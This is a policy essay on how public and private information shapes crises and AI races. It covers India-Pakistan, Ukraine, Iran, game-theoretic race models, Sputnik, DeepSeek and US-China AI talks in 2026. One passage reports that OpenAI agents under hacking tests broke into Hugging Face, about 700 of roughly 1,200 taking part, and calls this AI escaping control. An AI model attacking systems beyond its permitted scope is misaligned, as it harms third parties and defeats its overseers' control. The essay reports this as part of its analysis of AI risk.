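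Khan (2025), in *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*, argues that the propaganda was a deliberate strategy. Digital Rights Foundation's *Disinformation Platform Power and the India Pakistan Crisis of 2025* (2026), a Pakistani study, also points to the growing use of artificial intelligence to spread false stories and hatred. BOOM's *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025) reports that 68 percent of the Indian fact-checker's work that month concerned the conflict, though that figure also reflects what fact-checkers chose to examine. Counting false posts doesn't show that they changed any decision in Delhi or Islamabad.

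Satellite images later showed that some of the claims were wrong. *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* examined images that showed damage at several Pakistani air bases and much less visible damage at Indian bases that Pakistan claimed to have hit. The images could not show how many jets India had lost, because aircraft wreckage is small and scattered. On 31 May, India's most senior military officer acknowledged that India had lost some jets but did not say how many.

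Each public could therefore point to real events as evidence of victory, Pakistanis to the jets and Indians to the air bases. In a Gallup Pakistan poll taken just after the ceasefire, more than nine in ten respondents said Pakistan had won. Pakistan soon promoted its army chief to field marshal, while the Indian prime minister told his country the operation had succeeded. Each side's belief that it had won probably made the ceasefire easier to defend, especially in Pakistan.

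But they did not bring it about quickly. Pakistan claimed a spectacular success on the first day, and the fighting continued for three more days. Indian channels also announced victories so large that a ceasefire was hard to explain. In the earlier example, B's public accepts a ceasefire if it thinks B has done 12 units of damage, but may see one as throwing away a victory if it thinks B has done 40 and A is about to collapse. Some Indians who had heard that Karachi's port was destroyed were furious when their government stopped fighting. They abused the foreign secretary, who had announced the ceasefire, until he restricted access to his X account.

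Arab News' *No truce in India-Pakistan disinformation war*, an AFP report, cites experts who say false claims of victory worsened tensions. Their view fits the first three days of the fighting better than the last. American and other diplomats were also pressing for a ceasefire, so no one can say how much either public's satisfaction helped bring it about. The pessimists have a stronger case here than in 2019, because much of the misinformation came from respected sources and raised expectations that neither army could meet.

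### The warnings about Ukraine

In the winter of 2021–22 the American government tried to prevent a war by publicizing what it knew about Russia's plans. From early December officials revealed that Russia was preparing an offensive against Ukraine with up to 175,000 troops. In February they said Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, using actors and corpses, as a pretext for invading. On 18 February President Biden said that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. Russia invaded on 24 February.

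The public warnings were accurate but did not stop the invasion, and neither did a private one. In November Biden had sent CIA director William Burns to tell the Russian government confidentially what the United States knew and what the consequences of an invasion would be. Neither public nor private warnings could help much if Putin had already decided that the war was worth fighting.

Fearon's theory suggests another reason. Washington was revealing Russia's plans, which Russian leaders already knew. Their dangerous mistake was underestimating Ukraine's strength, and many American officials made it too, expecting Kyiv to fall within days. If better information could have prevented the war, it would have had to be about how well Ukrainians would fight, and Ukraine's own government was not sure of that.

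The campaign did make invented pretexts less believable, and it gave governments that would later impose sanctions more time to prepare. But some allies remained sceptical, partly because of Iraq, and Ukraine's president complained in January that the warnings were causing panic and hurting the economy. Commercial satellite pictures let outsiders check part of the American case by showing Russian forces near the border, though those forces could have been a bluff. CNAS's *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky* (2022) says that once the war began, commercial imagery helped build support for Ukraine, guided its military planning and countered Russian falsehoods.

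Few of these warnings could restrain Putin through Russian public opinion. *Pre-war experimental evidence that Putin's propaganda elicited strong support for military invasion* reports that after researchers showed Russians stories about security threats from abroad, only one in four opposed using military force, and only 15 percent of Putin's supporters did. The researchers argue that this may have encouraged him to risk an invasion. Kant's hope that citizens would refuse a war depends on what they hear, and most Russians were hearing their government's account.

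### When governments can turn off the pictures

On 22 June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump said he had "completely and totally obliterated" them. Iran replied with a missile attack, announced beforehand, on an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. That day news organizations reported a leaked preliminary assessment by American military intelligence that the raids had set Iran's nuclear program back only by months. Payload's *Private Eyes in Space Add Context to US Strikes in Iran* notes that the administration had acknowledged that Iran probably still controlled its enriched uranium. Commercial satellite images showed holes in the ground, including one 18 feet across at Natanz, but did not show what was beneath them.

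Trump's claim gave him an easy reason to stop fighting, and the leak came too late to prevent that. This may be the clearest case of a comforting exaggeration doing more to end the fighting than an accurate account would have. But it did nothing about the uranium, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began another air campaign against Iran.

In the first days of that war, commercial images embarrassed Washington several times. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), CNN published pictures of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details. Other outlets used images to show that American forces had probably carried out a strike that killed 175 people at an Iranian school. Even accurate pictures can push in different directions, since reports of American deaths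 might create pressure to escalate and reports of the school strike might create pressure to stop.

On 6 March Planet Labs began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran. In April it began withholding the images indefinitely after the American government asked satellite companies to do so. The stated reason was that Iran might use them to choose targets. During the first delay, according to the Takshashila Institution (2026), authorized American government users reportedly kept immediate access, and images of Iran remained available to everyone. The public could therefore see new damage in Iran but not at American bases in the Gulf.

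Iran had other sources and released its own satellite images, which *The Washington Post* checked against older Planet images and European ones. Its reporters found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. As with the secret bombing of Cambodia, the restriction seems to have kept information from the public more effectively than from the enemy.

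Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, told the magazine that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem and that he was unsure the indefinite halt would. His suggestion resembles the selective openness that advocates of private diplomacy want, since the public would eventually see everything. But the fighting in both India-Pakistan crises lasted less than two weeks. During the delay, leaders could tell the kind of comforting stories that may have helped in 2019 and 2020, but they could also use a false story to justify an attack.

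## What models say about rivals seeing each other's progress in AI

In the crises described so far, governments mostly wanted to know whether a rival would fight. Companies and governments developing artificial intelligence compete for years, and each mainly wants to know how capable the others' technology is. A technology race can lead to war, but it can also lead to an accident if competitors neglect safety to save time, and the accident may hurt all of them.

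The race to build the first atomic bomb had some of these features. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recall that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the American government to wait for more calculations. The government was in a hurry partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. But better information might not have stopped the project, since the Americans tested their first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

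There have been too few such races to compare statistically, so researchers study them with mathematical models.

### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so safety work slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

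A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A higher *μ* means skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*, the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. To overtake it, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if Δ is less than *es*, and the leader can prevent it only by reducing its own safety to Δ/*e*. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90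 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, the chance is 20 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk, whoever they are racing against. If teams don't know their own capability, both choose *μ*/(2*e*), again up to 1. The table applies these formulas to a race between two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If both know both |
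|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the more teams know about capabilities, including their own, the greater the danger. Most of their table fits this conclusion, but they mention an exception, shown in the fourth row. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it is safer for both teams to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own.

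The exception matters because the first of the three information columns is the least realistic. In 2013 it was reasonable to say that nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies now test their own models constantly, so the practical question is whether they should also know about each other's models. In the paper's model, that depends on enmity and the importance of skill.

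The risk also depends on the number of teams. With *e* at 1 and *μ* at 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 42 to 67 percent when everyone knows everyone's capability, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

### Small and large gaps

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and each state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety level. The chance that state 1 wins is

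exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state whose performance is 0.2 better than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if it is 5, and 98 percent if it is 20. As *m* approaches infinity, the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues'.

States that learn they are far apart in AI capability compete less, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader has room to be careful. But if they learn they are close, both may cut back on safety to get ahead.

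The calming effect outweighs the danger from close races unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead nearly guarantees victory. When luck matters a lot, neither state gains much by cutting corners, even if the two are level, so they stay fairly careful. Knowing the gap then helps mainly by stopping weak states from gambling against rivals they can't catch. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with *μ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, shared knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition once *m* passes 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time. High decisiveness doesn't always make shared knowledge more dangerous, though, since the exception in the table above occurs in a race with no luck at all.

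Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as the science matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British were much more certain of success, and spending on the bomb rose sharply. If this is right, openness about capabilities is safer early in a race than near the end. Improving existing AI models seems more like the later stage, but nobody has measured *m* for AI.

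Emery-Xu and colleagues support the model with historical cases, some of which fit it better than others. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated the number of Soviet long-range missiles, hoping to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had discovered its lead.

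The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 better shows how learning that a rival is close can speed up a race. The American government had known about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated its progress. It then gave priority to its own delayed programme, failed in an attempt to launch a satellite in December, and put one in orbit in January.

South Africa is cited as an example of secrecy preventing a race. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and no rival started a programme in response. However, none of its neighbours was close to having a bomb, so the case is weak evidence about races between near equals.

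A newer model also finds that a small gap between rivals is dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes two states that choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, AI that would greatly exceed human abilities. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, but they may still pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough.

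The models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, which rules out the possibility that a state would rather lose safely than race. If instead a catastrophe is worth −*C*, a safe win 1 and a safe loss 0, a state certain to win by racing, but with a 15% risk of catastrophe, would expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*. It would rather lose safely once *C* is above about 5.7. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger this way. Two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though the calculation here does not depend on their politics.

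### Racing or pacing

In all these models, each competitor makes one decision and cannot react to what its rival does afterwards. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model two firms that can adjust their speed continuously, where 0 is pausing and 1 is racing. The "frontier" is the capability of the leading firm. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, and determines how much capability the world can handle. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, so that capability stays level with safety.

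If *D* is the distance by which the frontier exceeds the safety threshold, the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) is

λ(*D*) = 0 if *D* ≤ 0

λ(*D*) = λ₀ + φ(*D*) if *D* > 0

Here λ₀ is any sudden jump in risk at the threshold. The function φ starts at zero and never falls as *D* grows, though each additional step may add less risk than the one before. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability *A*₁ whose rival has capability *A*₂ earns exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂). Its profits rise at rate α with its own progress and fall at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

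Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing forever from the safety threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. They look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone. The last column of the table uses invented values, with α at 0.3 and β at 0.2 per year of full-speed progress, and safety advancing at half of full speed.

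| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 5% a year |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 5–15% a year |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only | Above 15% a year |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms prefer a race to joint pacing. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up if it alone slows down. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, racing forever is not a stable plan, even against a rival that always races.

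Between the cutoffs, both firms would do better by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race. Pacing can also fail if capability is already far above the safety threshold, because the firms would have to wait too long for safety to catch up.

### A hidden lead

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm's newest model stays hidden for a fixed period until the firm deploys it. Both firms have agreed to advance only as fast as safety does, but one secretly races. If safety advances at half of full speed and the hidden period lasts 12 months, the cheating firm makes 12 months of full-speed progress while its rival makes six, so it leads by six months' progress when the rival finds out. With a hidden period of two months, the lead is one month's progress. In general, the lead is (1 − *g*) times the hidden period, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full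 speed.

The cheater keeps its lead, because a rival that discovers the cheating can start racing too but cannot go faster than full speed. The longer the cheating stays hidden, the more the cheater gains. If safety research were faster, the same hidden period would produce a smaller lead. If it ran at nine-tenths of full speed, a firm that raced secretly for 12 months would gain a little over one month's progress.

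Whether this destroys an agreement depends on the hazard. The next table continues the invented example and shows the longest hidden period at which joint pacing remains an equilibrium under Fudenberg and Koh's condition. In this example, the hazard is the same at any distance above the safety threshold, and firms discount future profits at 20 percent a year.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest hidden period that allows pacing |
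|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% | 4 months |
| 6% | 8 months |
| 7% | 17 months |
| 10% | 4 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

At a hazard of 6 percent, the firms can keep pacing if new models stay hidden for two months but not if they stay hidden for 12. At 4 percent, disclosure doesn't help because the firms want to race anyway. At 10 percent, they fear disaster enough to keep pacing in either case. The difference between two months and 12 matters only in a fairly narrow range of risk in this example, although other values would move or widen that range.

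Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, which tests AI systems, could shorten the hidden period. In the model, this would help only if the evaluator's findings reached the rival firm quickly. Even then, pacing would be possible but not certain, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium, however long the hidden period is.

The model also assumes that a hidden AI system causes no harm until it is deployed. That is a strong assumption, and the METR report the paper cites on the gap between internal and public AI models is itself about risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If hidden systems can cause a disaster, a long hidden period is more dangerous than the model implies.

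### How fast the news travels

The companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers firms that can stop permanently but cannot slow down and speed up again. In this model, the danger comes from developing more advanced technology, so there is no further risk once both firms stop.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race has an upper limit. At some point the risk becomes high enough that a firm would stop if it knew its rival's technology would advance no further. If it stops there, its rival sees this and stops too. Both firms can foresee this, so neither goes past that point.

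This reasoning fails if news travels slowly. A firm that stops loses ground to a rival that hasn't noticed, and it is still exposed to the danger from its rival's work. In one numerical example, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 periods on average to find out that its rival has stopped. Disaster is certain in that equilibrium, though the firms may instead reach one in which they both stop. If news travels fast enough, the race ends in every equilibrium, and the average overshoot of the limit is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

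Faster news can also make things worse if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. Both could agree to stop on a certain date, but each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. The faster the news, the less a firm risks by waiting for confirmation, and if both wait, neither stops.

In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, meaning willing to stop at all. If news of the rival takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, stopping together on an agreed date is one possible equilibrium. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, both firms race until disaster. With a shorter delay, a firm is willing to stop first because a rational rival will follow almost immediately. Partial transparency is worse here than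 either more or less of it, but in this example the problem arises only if firms put the chance of a rational rival between about 7 and 12 percent.

### Why the models disagree

The models disagree partly because they concern different information. Armstrong and Emery-Xu study competitors that learn a rival's position in the race, which gives them a reason to hurry if the rival is close. Fudenberg and Koh mostly study competitors that can see whether a rival is slowing down. A competitor then has a reason not to hurry, because it knows its rival will notice and respond.

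This matters a great deal when two competitors know they are exactly level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, so when the lead Δ is zero, neither competitor takes precautions and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also start level and know it, but both can keep to a slower pace, because a firm that speeds up will eventually face a rival that races too. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information might play a different role if competitors could make agreements and base their behaviour on what they saw.

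Which model fits better therefore depends on whether companies or governments can respond to each other before one of them wins. Seeing how far a rival has got mostly encourages them to cut corners if the race will end before they can react, but watching how the rival behaves is more useful if the race will last for years. An inspector might in principle confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed speed without revealing how advanced its models are, but in practice, evidence that a company has slowed down usually also shows roughly what it has built.

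In all of these models, the information is true, so a rival cannot bluff, as Khrushchev did about his missiles, or deceive an inspector. Emery-Xu and colleagues also leave out spying and voluntary disclosure, so their model cannot show which kinds of information a state would choose to reveal.

### Rivals without voters

When Emery-Xu and colleagues call information "public", they mean only that both competitors have it. In their model, a confidential report from one government to the other would have the same effect as a front-page story. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could also learn everything they need from an inspector who published nothing. Both results depend on what rivals know, which private disclosure can provide, so they give no particular reason to inform the public.

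None of the models includes voters, newspapers or nationalist pressure. Sputnik alarmed American newspaper readers as well as the government, but Emery-Xu and colleagues' model includes only the government's reaction. We therefore cannot use it to determine whether the United States would have responded the same way if it had learned of the launch secretly.

The models give some idea of how much public opinion could matter. If news of a rival's progress made people more hostile to the rival, and leaders came to share or fear that hostility, enmity would rise. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with *μ* at 2 and both teams' capabilities known, raising enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from 23 to 42 percent. Letting the teams see each other's capabilities while *e* stays at 0.5 increases the risk much less, from 19 to 23 percent.

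News about the dangers of AI could instead make competitors more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that competitors take at least as much care, and often more, when they think a disaster would be worse. They suggest that democracies may be more careful for this reason, although a democracy will cut corners if an autocratic rival does. Publicity could therefore make an AI race more or less dangerous, depending on whether it raises fear of the rival more than fear of the technology.

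## Whether public news of AI progress has calmed or fed rivalry

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and most Americans paid little attention. Less than six weeks later it launched Sputnik on the same type of rocket, and Americans reacted far more strongly. The launch revealed little about Soviet missiles that the August announcement hadn't, but anyone with a suitable radio could hear the satellite pass overhead.

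### The missile gap

Democrats in Congress held hearings on how President Eisenhower had let the country fall behind. Newspapers published leaked parts of the Gaither report, a secret study that warned of Soviet missiles. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that the Soviet Union would have 1,000 long-range missiles by 1961, but it turned out to have four.

Eisenhower had better evidence than his critics. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found few signs of a large missile force, but he kept the flights secret and so could not cite the photographs. Publishing them might not have ended the scare, because they covered only a small part of the country and the Air Force believed in the missile gap despite having access to them. The evidence became much stronger only after August 1960, when the first American spy satellite returned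 its film.

In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in missiles. In February 1961 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. The next month Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the missile programs anyway. Secrecy helps to explain how the scare began, but domestic politics is a better explanation for the build-up continuing after McNamara's remark.

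In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, finally said publicly that the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union. The news was accurate. It reassured Americans but humiliated and alarmed Khrushchev, and many historians count his exposed weakness among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba.

### DeepSeek in Washington and Beijing

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best publicly available American ones on many reasoning tests, and let anyone download it. A week later DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart, and Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, though he also said cheaper AI could be a good thing.

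Much of the alarm came from a claim that DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million. In a public report on V3, the model from which it developed R1, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated in the report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators misled people by comparing it with American companies' whole budgets.

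DeepSeek's release changed American policy less than the comparisons to Sputnik suggest. Trump signed his order to remove barriers to American AI leadership on 23 January, four days before the market fell. Afterwards, several states and federal agencies banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, allowed them again that summer, and later permitted licensed sales of the more powerful H200. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the loosening of these controls as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

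Public news of AI progress had a clearer effect on arguments about regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies and politicians used Chinese progress as a reason to avoid safety rules. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law. Abiri draws the opposite lesson from Chinese progress, arguing that if a rival can catch up within months, a country gains little lasting advantage by giving up safety rules for speed.

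His evidence includes a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in 13 months. The figures come from Stanford's AI Index, which used scores from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The models did get closer, but the percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. If the American model scores 1,373 and the Chinese one 1,350, the gap is 1.7 percent, and the scoring formula implies that voters prefer the American model 53 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave that preference unchanged but cut the gap to 1 percent.

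Beijing celebrated DeepSeek and became more protective of it. Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, met Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out and attended a meeting with Xi Jinping the next month. *The Wall Street Journal* then reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would give away secrets. In April Xi called for self-reliance in AI and for systems to warn of its risks.

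None of this shows that China had decided to race to superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues think it has not, at least judging by its public behaviour. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also warn that repeating the story could lead China to start racing.

### When a lead does not reassure

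Accurate news about a rival ought to calm rivalry when the rival is behind. Katzke and Futerman (2024) give an example in *The Manhattan Trap*. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally disastrous, they will build it. If better information persuaded them that China's chance was only 5 percent, they would wait.

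In practice, public information about AI progress may not calm the rivalry. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that public evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones, yet Americans keep hearing that China is catching up or about to win. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody gave her a clear answer.

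Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks people mistake official ambitions for achievements and resources for usable capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn the extra power into comparable computing. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, although people point to famous researchers who went home to China.

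Her account fits some of what officials say. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was probably "many years behind" in chips and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. But her evidence about Washington comes largely from conversations, and a government could reasonably want a large lead if it doubted the measurements. Company claims and benchmark scores are noisy, which gives it some reason for doubt and lets a worried reader dismiss the reassuring ones and remember the alarming ones, as Nasser may have done with the Israeli press.

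### News of a shared danger

Some of the most important AI news of 2026 was about systems escaping their makers' control. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

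News that an AI system has escaped human control differs from news of Sputnik because it gives the American and Chinese governments something to fear besides each other. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. A report that an American system has escaped may therefore alarm Beijing, but it also shows Beijing a danger that its own laboratories could face.

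On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", following a July letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. But Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, and should keep that lead as large as possible. Readers in Beijing could correctly take the essay as both an admission of danger and a plan to hold China back.

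Trump rejected the advice the next day. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings and told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". Yet his government was about to open talks with China. The table compares some of Washington's public statements with its actions.

| 2026 | Public words | Actions |
|---|---|---|
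| Early to mid-September | Bessent says "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race | Bessent proposes an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials |
| Late September | Trump has said he wants to keep the American lead | The two governments announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| November | Trump tells Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposes "globalist regulation" | Trump and Xi agree that humans must be involved in major military decisions that use AI; Washington tightens chip restrictions |

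Bessent gave much the same warning about China and AI in June (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*) and September (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates his proposal to 20 September and notes that he kept chip controls out of it. A Chinese analyst who followed only the speeches would have missed this proposal, the most cooperative thing Bessent did that month. The speeches were still informative because the chip restrictions matched them, and an analyst who followed only the talks would have been surprised in November.

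Public alarm about AI probably made the subject harder to leave off the agenda for the September summit, but the evidence does not show that it brought about the talks. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says that concern about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, and the timing fits. But Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024, long before the Hugging Face attack, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so governments can evidently reach such understandings without a public alarm.

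### From the summit to Shenzhen

The two governments described even their agreement differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange to occur by November, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" that would meet in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, used the American name. The difference is mostly cosmetic, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, but each government was plainly writing for its own readers as well as the other government.

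On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They would share safety information privately while continuing to compete.

Before the next summit, American newspapers reported that security services suspected a businesswoman linked to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised secrets. Huang resigned before the summit. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. *The Jensen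 Huang Panic*, a column in the Hindustan Times, described the scandal as an opportunity for Trump's opponents. The scandal may have added to the pressure for restrictions, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later anyway. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes them holding hands and hugging briefly. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He added that this had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. According to China's official account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more broadly for the two countries to keep AI under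 human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

At that week's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump said he would not let anyone "control or stifle" the technology. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's appeals for international cooperation and open-source AI. Those appeals also serve Chinese interests, because countries that adopt free Chinese models depend less on American ones.

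American public opinion wasn't pushing Trump to race. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 67 percent disapproved of his handling of it, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). After Sputnik, by contrast, Eisenhower faced political pressure to do more. The survey shows that publicity about AI doesn't necessarily make people demand a faster race, but also that public concern can do little to constrain a president who disagrees. Respondents might also answer differently if told that China would keep going.

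Some signs of worry have appeared in China too. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) wrote on 1 December that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. This is a columnist's opinion, and it remains unclear what Chinese companies have changed in response to American incidents.

### Four audiences for disclosure

Publishing is only one way for an AI company to tell people what it has built or what has gone wrong. Its choice of audience affects who can act on the information and who can misuse it.

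| Audience | Example from 2026 | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Reports on the Hugging Face attack | Nobody can quietly ignore it | Can inflame rivalry and reveal capabilities |
| The company's own government | Plans for an American system for reporting incidents | Officials can investigate and require changes | The government may share the wish to win |
| A rival government | The US-China incident channel | Can prevent a dangerous misreading | The rival may not believe it |
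| Independent evaluators | Outside auditors for AI companies | Can check claims without publishing secrets | Depends on access and independence |

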